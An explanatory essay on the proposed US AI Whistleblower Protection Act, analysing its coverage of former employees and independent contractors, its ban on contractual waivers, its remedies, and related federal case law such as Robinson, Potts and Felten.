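# Who the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover, and its ban on waivers

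## The bill and how a law against retaliation works

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would make it unlawful for an employer to punish someone for reporting certain dangers and legal violations connected with artificial intelligence. Six senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), numbered H.R. 3460, has the same text and was introduced the same day. Neither has become law. The text is a few pages long, and much of it repeats wording from older statutes that protect whistleblowers (workers who report misconduct by their employer) in other industries. How much it would change for people at AI companies depends largely on how it defines the people and employers it covers, and on its rule that no contract can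 waive the protection.

### Dismissal at will, and the exceptions

Employment in the United States is "at will" by default, meaning that an employer may dismiss a worker at any time, for a bad reason or for none, unless a contract or a law forbids the particular reason. (Montana is the only state that generally requires good cause once a probationary period is over.) An engineer who is dismissed after warning about a dangerous product therefore has no claim merely because the dismissal was unfair. A law must prohibit dismissal for that reason, and the engineer must meet the law's terms.

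Congress has mostly written laws against retaliation by private employers one industry at a time. It covered nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, now enforces more than 20 of these laws, according to its *Whistleblower Protection*. OSHA's list of subjects includes railroads, pipelines, food safety, tax and money laundering.

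Whistleblower protections vary from law to law. According to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a report for the House of Representatives by the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a worker has 30 days to complain under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, while a federal employee has three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Some laws cover job applicants, interns and volunteers, but many do not. The technology industry has no whistleblower law of its own, so its workers have to rely on more general ones when they apply, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies.

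Workers who report a danger from AI often cannot show that anyone broke the law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose safety tests reveal that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think anyone could get around, and it misdescribes the test results in public. An employee reports this in confidence to a government agency and loses their job. It is far from certain that the company broke any law, and in June 2025 the most important protection for workers at the leading AI companies was a California statute that covered only reports of lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an open letter from a year earlier, in which thirteen current and former employees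 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Where the bill settles each point

A lawyer reading a law against retaliation checks whom it protects, which employers it binds, which reports count, and what a worker can recover if the employer retaliates. The definitions in S. 1792 settle the first two. Section 2(6) defines a "covered individual" to include current and former employees and current and former independent contractors. Section 2(8) defines an "employer" as any person engaged in or affecting commerce who pays a covered individual any compensation for work. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require that the business develop AI, so a hospital or bank that only uses an AI system would count as an employer, just as an AI laboratory would.

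Section 3(a) prohibits an employer from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a covered individual, or treating that person worse in any other way, because of a lawful report. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) reprints an almost identical sentence from the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which also mentions the terms of "post-employment". The bill's main addition to that sentence is its mention of contractors. The similarity matters in practice because judges tend to interpret a repeated phrase as earlier courts did.

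The bill protects two kinds of report. The first concerns an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse through which someone could steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. The second concerns an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Workers may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They may also report within the company to a supervisor, or to anyone they reasonably believe has authority to investigate, stop or otherwise act on the misconduct. The bill also protects testifying or assisting in an official investigation. A worker who reasonably believes that the conduct qualifies is protected even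 if mistaken.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its wording about failing to respond appropriately, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They think a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. The reasonable-belief standard partly answers this objection, because a worker would only have to prove that it was reasonable to think the response inadequate. Still, a company that had held a meeting and written a memorandum could dispute this, which would take time and money.

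Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws, which are multiplying faster than federal ones. As drafted, the bill would protect a researcher who reports that an employer is ignoring California's safety rules only if the same facts also point to a federal violation, a substantial danger or a security lapse. A state agency could arguably receive a protected report, though, because the bill does not limit the regulatory and law enforcement agencies that can receive reports to "Federal" ones, as the Anti-Money Laundering Act does.

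The press and the public are not among the recipients, so a worker who sends a test report to a newspaper, posts it online or gives it to a campaign group gets no protection from section 3(a). Bullock and Arnold regard this limit as sensible, since a broader law might let a disgruntled employee pass valuable technical secrets to competitors. Gitau and colleagues would make an exception where the official channels have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent. They concede that letting employees go straight to the public would be unprecedented in the United States, but the Congressional Research Service's collection includes a 1980 statute that forbids school agencies to punish an employee for bringing an asbestos problem to public attention. That precedent is narrow, because the statute binds only public bodies and concerns a single hazard that involves no significant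 trade secrets.

Under section 3(b), a worker must first take a complaint to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who wins is entitled to reinstatement with the same seniority; twice the back pay owed, with interest; compensatory damages, including litigation costs, expert witness fees and reasonable attorneys' fees; and any other remedy that the Secretary or the court thinks appropriate. The bill does not offer whistleblowers rewards like those the Securities and Exchange Commission pays (more than $2.2 billion since 2012, by Bullock and Arnold's figure), and it does not fine the company.

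Much then depends on proving the employer's motive. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. For disputes like this, the bill uses the burdens of proof from the airline statute of 2000. The worker has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, which is much easier than showing that it was the main one. The employer is then liable unless it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. Relying on the airline statute also has a drawback for workers. The bill gives them years to go to court, but they must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, and the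 airline statute's deadline is 90 days.

### The papers a worker signs

These rights would offer little protection if an employer could get workers to sign them away. Section 3(c) therefore provides that the rights and remedies in section 3 survive "any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment", including an agreement to arbitrate or mediate before seeking relief. Section 3(c) is relevant to four common contract terms.

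A nondisclosure agreement forbids a worker to reveal specified confidential information. These agreements are common in the technology industry and ordinarily protect trade secrets, but an employer can word one broadly enough to cover safety test results or conversations with a regulator. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, so a former employee may breach it by repeating an unflattering fact that is already public. A release is a promise not to bring legal claims, usually all claims the worker has against the employer up to the day of signing, including those the worker does not know about. An arbitration agreement moves disputes from court to a private arbitrator, and workers generally sign it when they are hired, well before any dispute arises.

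Workers sign such agreements when they start a job because the job depends on it, and when they leave because the employer often controls money they want. That money may be severance pay, which American law does not generally require, so an employer can attach conditions to it. At AI companies it may also be equity, meaning shares or similar interests in the company. Self-reported pay data that Gitau and colleagues cite put the median total pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Because equity vests over years and its holders can sell only at certain times, a departing worker may have several years' salary tied up in it. A threat to that sum is much harder to ignore than the loss of a few months' severance. That is why OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which put vested equity at stake, caused a national controversy.

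Bullock and Arnold think state law might already defeat some attempts to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower. But a worker who has signed one cannot be sure of that without a lawsuit, and may keep quiet rather than risk being sued by a very large company. The bill's sponsors share this concern. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) blames restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for a "chilling effect" on disclosures to the federal government, including Congress.

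### Sponsors and status

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, leads the Senate bill. Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Brian Schatz co-sponsored it from its introduction, and BillTrack50 now also lists Elissa Slotkin, for a total of four Democrats and three Republicans. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the House bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and BillTrack50 lists eight House sponsors, six of them Democrats. Obernolte also led the push for a 2025 proposal to override state AI laws, so support for the bill extends beyond people who favour regulating the industry. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, and they saw no substantial opposition from companies.

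The available records show no movement on the bill since it was introduced and referred to committee. On the day of introduction, the Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, not to the Judiciary Committee that Grassley chairs, and the House referred H.R. 3460 to its Committee on Education and Workforce. In May 2026, Bill Sponsor's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, showed no House vote and no action after the referral. In July, PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the Senate bill in committee, and in August Sayidali and colleagues were urging Congress to expand the proposals. These records don't rule out a hearing or committee vote in the autumn, but as of early December 2026 there is no sign that either chamber has passed the bill.

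The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. The sponsors could introduce the same text again in the 120th Congress, but it would have a new number, need a new referral and start with no cosponsors. It would also face a different majority, since Democrats take control in January, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Whistleblower protections could also pass as part of a broader bill. Lieu has sponsored a wider AI bill that includes whistleblower provisions, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *ai bill would crack down deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*.

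## Former employees and the court cases that decided whether they were protected

The U.S. Senate text of the bill refers twice to people who have left their jobs. The definition of a covered individual includes "an employee, including a former employee", and section 3(a) forbids discrimination in the terms and conditions of "employment or post-employment". The second phrase is not redundant, because the definition determines who is protected and section 3(a) determines what treatment is prohibited.

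The definition determines who can claim protection, and the prohibition determines which acts are unlawful. If the definition did not include former employees, a company could argue that someone who first reported a danger after resigning was not an employee at the time and so had no rights under the bill. If the prohibition covered only the terms of employment, a court could let a former employee sue but limit the case to what the company did before that person left. Federal courts have disagreed for decades about older statutes that lack explicit wording on one or both points.

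### Four cases under older statutes

Shell Oil fired Charles Robinson in 1991. He filed a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, alleging that Shell had fired him because of his race. While the charge was pending, he applied for a job at another company, which asked Shell for a reference. Robinson claimed that Shell gave him a bad one in retaliation for the charge. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to retaliate against "any of his employees or applicants for employment", and Robinson was neither when Shell gave the reference. A federal appeals court rejected his claim for that reason, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *Robinson v. Shell Oil Co.* (1997).

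Justice Clarence Thomas conceded that "employees" seems at first to mean people who still have the job, but Title VII did not expressly limit the word to them. It defined an employee as someone "employed by an employer", and Thomas thought "employed" could as easily mean "was employed". Another section allowed the "reinstatement" of employees, which makes sense only for people who have lost their jobs. The justices therefore found the word ambiguous and turned to the law's purpose. If employers could freely punish former staff, they would have a reason to fire anyone likely to complain, and workers could not safely complain about being fired. Thomas also mentioned a statute in which Congress had expressly defined "employee" to include a former employee. The AI bill does the same, so its protection of former employees doesn't depend on a court resolving that ambiguity.

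A court can avoid a precedent about an ambiguous statute by finding that the statute before it is clear. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Wyoming and four other states, did this in *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education, Inc* (2018). The case concerned the False Claims Act, which penalises people who defraud the federal government and protects employees who try to stop them. Debbi Potts ran a college campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, until she resigned in July 2012. She said she resigned because the college was deceiving its accreditor. That September the college agreed to pay her $7,000 and to support her claim for unemployment benefits. In return she promised not to file complaints with any government or regulatory agency, to take any complaint to the college's own telephone line, and not to disparage the college maliciously.

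Potts then criticised the college in an e-mail to another former employee, and the college sued her in a Colorado court to get its $7,000 back. In February 2013 she sent a complaint to the accreditor. In response, the college added one sentence to its lawsuit, alleging that this complaint also breached the agreement. Potts argued in federal court that the added sentence was unlawful retaliation, because a college that breaks accreditation standards can lose its right to federal student aid.

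Potts lost because she no longer worked for the college when it retaliated. The False Claims Act lists six kinds of retaliation: discharge, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment, and other discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment". The judges thought that an employer could do four of these only to a current employee. An employer can also threaten or harass a former employee, but the judges applied the rule that words grouped in a list should have related meanings, so they limited threats and harassment to current employees as well. They excluded former employees whether they had reported before or after leaving. The judges wrote that Potts's arguments about the need to protect whistleblowers were "for Congress".

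One of Potts's arguments shows why the bill needs the phrase "post-employment" in section 3(a). She pointed to a Labor Department regulation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which has a very similar list of forbidden acts. The regulation defines an employee to include someone "formerly working" for the company. The judges answered that this might mean only that a former employee can sue over retaliation during the job. Without the phrase "post-employment", a company could say the same of the bill's definition.

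Three years later, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, read the same sentence of the False Claims Act the other way in *United States ex rel. Felten v. William Beaumont Hosp* (2021). The plaintiff, David Felten, was a doctor who in 2010 had accused his Michigan hospital of paying other doctors kickbacks for referring patients covered by federal health programmes. The hospital later ended his employment. Felten alleged that it then maligned him to other institutions, undermining his applications to almost forty of them.

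Two of the three judges ruled that the Act could protect him. They pointed out that an employer can threaten, harass or discriminate against someone who has already left. They also noted that some terms of employment outlast the job, such as confidentiality agreements, promises not to work for a competitor, and severance pay. As in Robinson, the judges worried that employers would fire a whistleblower first and retaliate afterwards. Judge Richard Griffin dissented because he thought the word "employee" plainly excludes someone who no longer works for the employer.

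The Supreme Court declined to hear the hospital's appeal in January 2022, according to Law360's *David Felten, et al v. William Beaumont Hospital, et al*, so the disagreement stands. Giorgio (2026), in *Protection to “Infinity and Beyond”*, found no other appeals court that has decided the question and reports that most district courts agree with the Tenth Circuit. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the leading American AI laboratories, therefore has yet to rule.

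Giorgio also agrees with the Tenth Circuit and doubts that excluding former employees discourages reports of fraud. Whistleblowers filed 979 suits under the False Claims Act in the 2024 fiscal year, up from 713 the year before, although most courts that have considered the question deny former employees protection. This is weak evidence about the AI industry because the AI bill offers no reward, while a successful whistleblower under the False Claims Act can receive up to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, which may be worth the risk of a ruined career.

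The Supreme Court ruled in another former worker's case in June 2025, and this time the worker lost. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stanley v. City of Sanford* (2025), a firefighter retired with Parkinson's disease after 19 years of service. If she had completed 25 years, as she had planned, the city would have given her medical benefits until she was 65. It gave people on disability retirement only two years of benefits, and she sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Act forbids discrimination against a "qualified individual", someone who "can perform" the job that the person "holds or desires". Justice Neil Gorsuch relied on the present tense of those verbs. In a passage that SCOTUSblog quotes, he wrote that they suggest the statute does not cover retirees who "neither hold nor desire a job" when the alleged discrimination occurs.

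Stanley did not overrule Robinson. Gorsuch distinguished Title VII, which lacks those present-tense verbs. The case also did not concern retaliation, which the disability law covers in a separate clause protecting "any individual". The Congressional Research Service thinks a worker in Robinson's position could probably still sue under that clause. Stanley matters to the AI bill mainly because the Court paid close attention to tense, and the bill's definition of an employer also depends on a present-tense verb. The Court issued the decision five weeks after the bill was introduced.

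### An employer that no longer "pays"

Section 2(8) defines an employer as a person who "pays" a covered individual for work, and a company has usually stopped paying someone who has left. The company's lawyers could cite Stanley to argue that it is no longer that person's employer and so is not bound by section 3(a).

The argument ought to fail. It would let a company do exactly what the word "post-employment" forbids, and judges avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The provisions around the disputed definition in Stanley mentioned employees and applicants, so Gorsuch could treat the whole scheme as one for people who had or wanted a job, but the AI bill expressly names former employees. Robinson helps the worker less here than it might seem to, because "employed" can refer to the past and "pays" ordinarily does not. Congress could remove the difficulty by writing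 "pays or has paid". As the bill stands, a former employee would probably win on this point but might have to litigate it.

### The Potts case with an AI company

Suppose that Potts had led a testing team at an AI company and resigned because she believed it was deceiving a federal regulator about its test results. She signs the same agreement for the same $7,000 and criticises the company in an e-mail to a former colleague, and the company sues to recover the money. She then reports the deception to the regulator, and the company adds the report to its lawsuit as a second breach. (The real Potts wrote to an accreditor, which might not count as a "regulatory or law enforcement agency" under the bill.)

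The Act would change the result at the step where the Tenth Circuit stopped. Potts would be a covered individual as a former employee, and the company could not defeat her retaliation claim merely by showing that it retaliated after she resigned. Her report would be protected if she reasonably believed that the deception broke federal law. She would have little trouble proving the company's motive for the added sentence, because that sentence gives her report as the reason for the company's claim against her.

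Potts would still have to show that the new claim was one of the acts that section 3(a) forbids. The bill does not define "post-employment", but the word most naturally covers anything that continues or arises between a company and a worker after the job ends, including an agreement signed two months after a resignation. She could also argue that the added claim was a threat or harassment. The Tenth Circuit's opinion would help her here, because the judges concluded that "in the terms and conditions of employment" qualified only the general words at the end of the list. If a court read the bill's list the same way, she could complain of a threat or harassment without showing that it affected any particular term.

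The company could probably still pursue its original claim. It sued over the e-mail before Potts reported anything, and a former colleague is not among the recipients the bill protects, so it would have strong evidence that it would have sought the $7,000 even if she had reported nothing. Potts had also resigned before all of this, so the lawsuit cost her no wages and there would be no back pay to double. She might recover only the expense of fighting the added claim and any other remedy the court thought appropriate. Her promise not to complain to regulators is a separate obstacle, which falls under the ban on waivers in section 3(c).

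### Reports made before and after leaving

Felten reported the kickbacks while he worked at the hospital, and the retaliation at issue in his appeal came after he left. Potts complained to the accreditor seven months after she resigned from the college. The bill would cover people in both positions because it protects "any lawful act done by the covered individual" and does not require that person to have been an employee at the time. Someone like Felten, who was an employee when he made his report, would rely mainly on the word "post-employment". Someone like Potts would also rely on the definition, which includes former employees, because she did not work at the college when she complained or when it retaliated.

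The Tenth Circuit objected that, on Potts's reading, a former employee could wait "years upon years" before reporting and then sue over any retaliation. The bill allows this, because it sets no limit on the time between leaving and reporting. It also does not require the worker to have learned of the danger on the job. An engineer who left a laboratory in 2024 and heard from a friend in 2027 about a security lapse there could report it and be protected from retaliation. This is unusually generous, but it does not leave the company open to lawsuits indefinitely, because the engineer can sue only if the company retaliates, and the time limits for suing begin then or later.

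Reporting within the company is more awkward for a former employee, who no longer has a supervisor there. The engineer would have to write to someone at the company they reasonably believe has authority to act on the problem. The head of security would probably qualify, but a former manager on an unrelated team might not. A former employee who is unsure would be safer going to a regulator.

### What a company can do to someone who has left

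Stopping a benefit is the clearest example of discrimination in the terms of post-employment. The Sixth Circuit cited a 1987 case in which another appeals court held that the age discrimination law's ban on retaliation protected a former employee after the company stopped paying severance. The same reasoning would apply under the bill if an AI company withdrew a former employee's severance or health insurance because that person had reported something. The firefighter in Stanley would have no such claim, because the city limited benefits for everyone on disability retirement and was not punishing her for reporting anything.

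The remedy for a lost benefit is less clear. The bill doubles "back pay", and a company could argue that severance or insurance is not pay for work the person would otherwise have done. The worker could still seek compensatory damages for the loss, but the bill does not double those. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to name equity among its remedies, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares.

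Lawsuits are harder to judge because companies sometimes have good reason to sue people who leave. An engineer who copies model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and takes them to a competitor has not done a "lawful act", and the bill would not prevent a suit over the theft even if the engineer had also reported a safety problem. Even a weak suit can harm a former employee, who has to pay lawyers while the case goes on. The bill provides relief to a worker who "prevails", which may take years. Gitau and colleagues want courts to be able to order a company to stop once there is reasonable cause to believe it is retaliating. Such an order would help a former employee facing a lawsuit more than double back pay would.

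Robinson complained of a bad reference. Section 3(a) does not list bad references, but they fit its general ban on discrimination because companies ordinarily give references for former employees. An employer could defend a bad reference by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have said the same if the employee had not made the report.

Companies rarely tell an applicant what a former employer said about them, so the worker may not find out about the reference before the 90 days for complaining to the Labor Department run out. The bill's longer periods apply only to the later court action. They are six years from the violation and three years from when the worker learned, or should have learned, the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. The wording is unclear, but Gitau and colleagues take the deadline to be the later of the first two dates. The ten-year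 limit would serve no purpose if the earlier date controlled. Gitau and colleagues also propose presuming retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a report, but this would do little for someone who applies for a new job a year after reporting.

Blacklisting ordinarily means marking someone as a person other employers should not hire, which goes further than giving one bad reference. Felten alleged blacklisting, but he did not argue until the appeal that the False Claims Act covers it, so the Sixth Circuit left that question to the trial court. Unlike the False Claims Act, the bill mentions blacklisting. It also forbids an employer to act "directly or indirectly", so a company could not escape liability by having a recruiter or an investor warn other employers.

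The bill is much less clear about a company that refuses to hire a whistleblower on its own initiative. Suppose a second AI laboratory reads about an engineer's report in the news and rejects their application because of it. The engineer could argue that, under the bill's literal definitions, the laboratory is an employer because it pays its own staff, and the engineer is a covered individual because they used to work for the first company. In Robinson, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the word "his" in Title VII's phrase "his employees" could exclude people who had never worked for the company they were suing. Section 3(a) of the bill has no such word and forbids an employer to discriminate against "a covered individual".

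The laboratory has the better argument, though. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work done for the payer, which suggests that the individual must have worked for that employer. The bill also doesn't list refusing to hire among the forbidden acts, or name job applicants among the people it covers. The Sixth Circuit took the same view of applicants when it extended the False Claims Act to former employees, reasoning that applicants, unlike former employees, have never worked for the employer. The engineer could point out that the bill's definition of a covered individual only "includes" the people it names, which leaves room for others, and that the Labor Department already counts applicants as employees under Sarbanes-Oxley. But a court would have to be willing to add a group that Title VII expressly protects and the bill leaves out. Unless the first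 company encouraged the rejection, the engineer would probably have no claim against anyone.

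## Independent contractors and the employers the bill binds

An independent contractor sells services to a business without joining its staff. AI laboratories use contractors for some of their safety testing, and a tester who spends months trying to break a model may know more about its dangers than most employees do. The bill expressly names contractors, whereas many American employment laws protect only an "employee" and give a contractor no claim, however obvious the retaliation.

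### How courts tell an employee from a contractor

Congress often uses the word "employee" without a helpful definition. The federal pension law, for example, defines it as "any individual employed by an employer". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company v. Darden* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what that meant for Robert Darden, who had run an agency selling only Nationwide's insurance policies. Nationwide ended the relationship in 1980, and he began selling competitors' policies from the same office. The company then refused him retirement benefits, and he could sue for them under the pension law only if he had been an employee.

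The justices unanimously held that when Congress doesn't usefully define "employee," it presumably means the traditional common-law relationship of master and servant. They sent the case back for the lower courts to apply that test. A court starts with the company's right to control how the work gets done, but no single factor is decisive. It also considers the skill required, who supplies the tools, where the work takes place and for how long, who sets the hours, and whether the company can assign extra projects. Other factors are the method of payment, benefits, tax treatment, the worker's freedom to hire assistants, and whether the work is part of the company's regular business.

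Minimum-wage and overtime law uses a broader "economic reality" test. Courts look at whether the worker depends on the business for a living or runs their own business. A tester who works for one laboratory for years, at rates the laboratory sets, might be an employee under this test and a contractor under Darden's. The two tests often give the same result. Workforce's *Appeals Court Rules Against Independent Contractor* describes a discrimination case in which the Ninth Circuit found "no functional difference" between three versions of the test for employee status and applied Darden's. The AI bill does not define "employee", so a court would probably start with Darden there too.

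The older case closest to a freelance AI tester's situation is the Third Circuit's *United States ex rel. Watson v. Connecticut General Life Insurance Company* (2004). Michael Watson reviewed disputed Medicare claims for an insurer. He said the insurer ended his contracts because he had reported it for misconduct, and he sued under the False Claims Act, which at the time protected only an "employee" from retaliation. Watson worked from California, while the insurer's own hearing officers reported daily to its headquarters in Tennessee. He used mostly his own equipment, set his own hours, sent invoices, and paid tax as a self-employed person. His contracts described him as an independent contractor. The work had lasted four years and overlapped with the insurer's regular business, which suggested that he was an employee, but the judges thought the other facts clearly outweighed this, so he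 had no retaliation claim.

The Fourth Circuit's *Vessell v. DPS Associates of Charleston, Incorporated* (1998) had reached the same result for a landscaper. An estate agent who managed homes for the government offered George Vessell too little to mow the lawns and suggested that he steal appliances to make up the difference. Vessell went to the FBI and helped it for months. After the sting, the estate agency gave him no more work, and he gave up landscaping. The judges admitted that a contractor should be no more at risk of losing work for exposing fraud than an employee, but they thought the word "employee" left them no choice. They added that a contractor, unlike an employee at will, can usually sue for breach of contract, though Vessell could not because the fraud tainted his agreement. The right to sue is little help to a freelancer whose contract expires, since the client has broken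 no promise by not offering another.

### What Congress changed in 2009

A 2008 Senate committee report, which Zuckerman Law's *False Claims Act Whistleblower Protection* reproduces, cited both cases and called the gap a "loophole". The following year, Congress extended the protection to any "employee, contractor, or agent".

A Michigan podiatrist, Ali El-Khalil, later relied on the new wording. He said he had reported fraudulent Medicare billing at a hospital, which then refused to renew his privileges to practise there. The hospital argued that the Act did not cover him. In 2020 a federal judge disagreed because doctors with such privileges can be independent contractors, according to Midpage's *El-Khalil, DPM v. Oakwood* (2020). El-Khalil still lost because he had sued five days late. In the Sixth Circuit's *El-Khalil v. Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2022), the judges counted the Act's three-year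 time limit from the hospital's final vote, while he had counted from the letter announcing it.

The 2009 amendment also deleted the words "by his or her employer", which left courts to decide whom a whistleblower could sue. According to Ropes & Gray's *Fifth Circuit Holds Non-Employee Agent Is Protected by False Claims Act's Retaliation* (2016), the Fifth Circuit revived a case against defendants who had never employed the plaintiff and set out how to decide which other relationships are enough like employment. The AI bill is narrower because only an "employer" can violate section 3(a), and whether someone is an employer depends on who pays.

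### A freelance tester who loses the work

Suppose an AI laboratory hires a freelance red-teamer, a tester who attacks a model to find out what harm it could do. It pays her $8,000 a month under a six-month contract that it has renewed twice. She tells a federal agency that the laboratory is ignoring results showing that the model can help disable a power grid. When the contract runs out, the laboratory does not renew it.

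She works at home on her own computer and sends invoices, so she would probably be a contractor under Darden, as Watson was. Under the bill she would not need to argue that she was an employee. Section 2(6) covers independent contractors, the laboratory counts as her employer because it pays her for work, and section 3(a) forbids discrimination in the terms of "work provided by the covered individual as an independent contractor".

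She would be less secure if she worked through her own company, as many freelancers do. The bill protects a covered "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and the laboratory could argue that it paid her company, not her. The False Claims Act has no such limit, and a federal judge in Tennessee applied its protection to a construction company, according to the National Law Review's *Can Government Contractor Bring False Claims Act Whistleblower Retaliation Claim*. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to say "person", which would include organisations. Under the current wording, a court could still disregard a one-woman company and protect the woman who does the work, but she would have to persuade it to do so.

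The laboratory would next argue that it took no action against her. Letting a contract expire is not obviously a "discharge", and an offer of future work is not a term of the old contract. El-Khalil lost a separate case on a similar point. Another hospital group declined to restore his privileges after they had lapsed, and the Sixth Circuit found no adverse action because his status had not changed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Detroit Medical Center Stops Podiatrist's Retaliation Appeal* (2021). That decision is not binding precedent. The red-teamer could also answer that the laboratory decided not to renew her contract while she still worked for it, and that two earlier renewals made a third likely. She would strengthen her case by asking for renewal before the contract ran out.

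Proving motive should be easier under the AI bill than under the False Claims Act. The Eleventh Circuit's model jury instruction, *12.9 False Claims Act Retaliation*, requires a plaintiff to show that the harm would not have happened without the report, while the AI bill requires only that the report contributed to the harm. The difference matters a great deal for freelancers, because a client can nearly always say that the project had finished or the budget had shrunk.

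She would have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, and it would be hard to tell when they began if the laboratory just stopped answering her messages. Vessell, for example, got no reply when he asked for more lawns.

The bill also covers contractors less completely after their work ends. For employees, section 3(a) mentions "post-employment", but the matching phrase for contractors mentions only the work they provide. If the laboratory gave her a bad reference a year later, it could argue that the reference had nothing to do with the terms of her work. She could reply that naming former contractors in the bill would make little sense if it left them unprotected in this way, and that the bill lists blacklisting and threats separately among the forbidden acts. Adding a reference to the period after a contract ends to the parenthesis would settle the question.

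### Reinstatement and back pay without a post or a salary

Reinstatement and double back pay fit a freelancer poorly, since a freelancer has no post to return to, no seniority and no salary. The False Claims Act has the same difficulty. Its text, reprinted in Morgan Verkamp's *31 U.S.C. 3730(h)* (2016), also gives both remedies to a "contractor, or agent", so Congress evidently thought they could work for people who are not on the payroll.

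For the red-teamer, reinstatement would most naturally mean another contract on the old terms. A court might hesitate to order one if the two sides no longer trusted each other, and even if it did, the laboratory might let the new contract lapse six months later. The court could award money for lost future work under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy", but the bill doubles only back pay.

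Her back pay would be the fees she lost. She would have earned $48,000 from the laboratory over another six months. If she earned $18,000 from other clients in the time that work would have taken, her loss is $30,000, which the bill would double to $60,000. The laboratory might argue that "back pay" means wages, and that it "owed" her nothing for work she never did. The second argument would also rule out the back pay that employees regularly recover for work their employers prevented them from doing. If the court accepted the first argument, she could still claim the $30,000 as compensatory damages, but it would not be doubled.

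### The definition of an employer, phrase by phrase

Section 2(8) of the U.S. Senate text begins with "any person", followed by a long list in parentheses, from officers and subcontractors to partnerships and any "other individual or entity". A company, a charity or a single researcher who hires an assistant could qualify as an employer.

The person must be "engaged in commerce or an industry or activity affecting commerce". The bill borrows part of this wording from a 1947 labour law. The borrowed part covers any activity in which a labour dispute would hinder commerce, so it excludes almost no business.

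The person must also pay "any compensation" to a covered individual. The bill sets no minimum amount or period, so a single fee for a week's testing should be enough. Finally, the payment must be "in exchange for" work that the individual provides to the payer. A laboratory that gives a university researcher an unconditional grant does not meet this requirement, because the researcher owes it no work in return. The same phrase makes coverage harder to establish for people whom one organisation pays to examine another's models.

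The definition sets no minimum for staff, revenue or computing power, although some later federal texts do set size thresholds. Title VII applies only to employers with at least 15 employees. According to Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, California's 2025 law on frontier AI is narrower still. Many of its protections apply only at developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and some only at those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors.

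A business that only uses AI could face a claim because the bill's definition of an AI violation includes the "use" of AI. K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare* (2025), written by lawyers who advise employers, gives the example of a laboratory technician who reports that a diagnostic tool is producing inaccurate cancer results. If the hospital ignored the danger and dismissed the technician for the report, the bill would apply even though the hospital had bought the tool from someone else. The bill would also protect a bank employee who reported that lending software violated federal discrimination law.

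The main limit on which employers the bill binds is the kind of technology involved. The bill excludes a "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation system, so it does not cover a firm merely because its staff write letters with predictive text. But the exclusion is part of the definition of an "artificial system", and one of the bill's five descriptions of AI does not use that term. That description covers "a set of techniques, including machine learning", and a worker could argue that the exclusion does not apply to it.

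The legal violation may be any federal violation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, even if it doesn't concern AI safety. Read literally, this would include a laboratory's failure to pay overtime to the people labelling its training data. The text doesn't require a closer connection to AI, though a court might well look for one.

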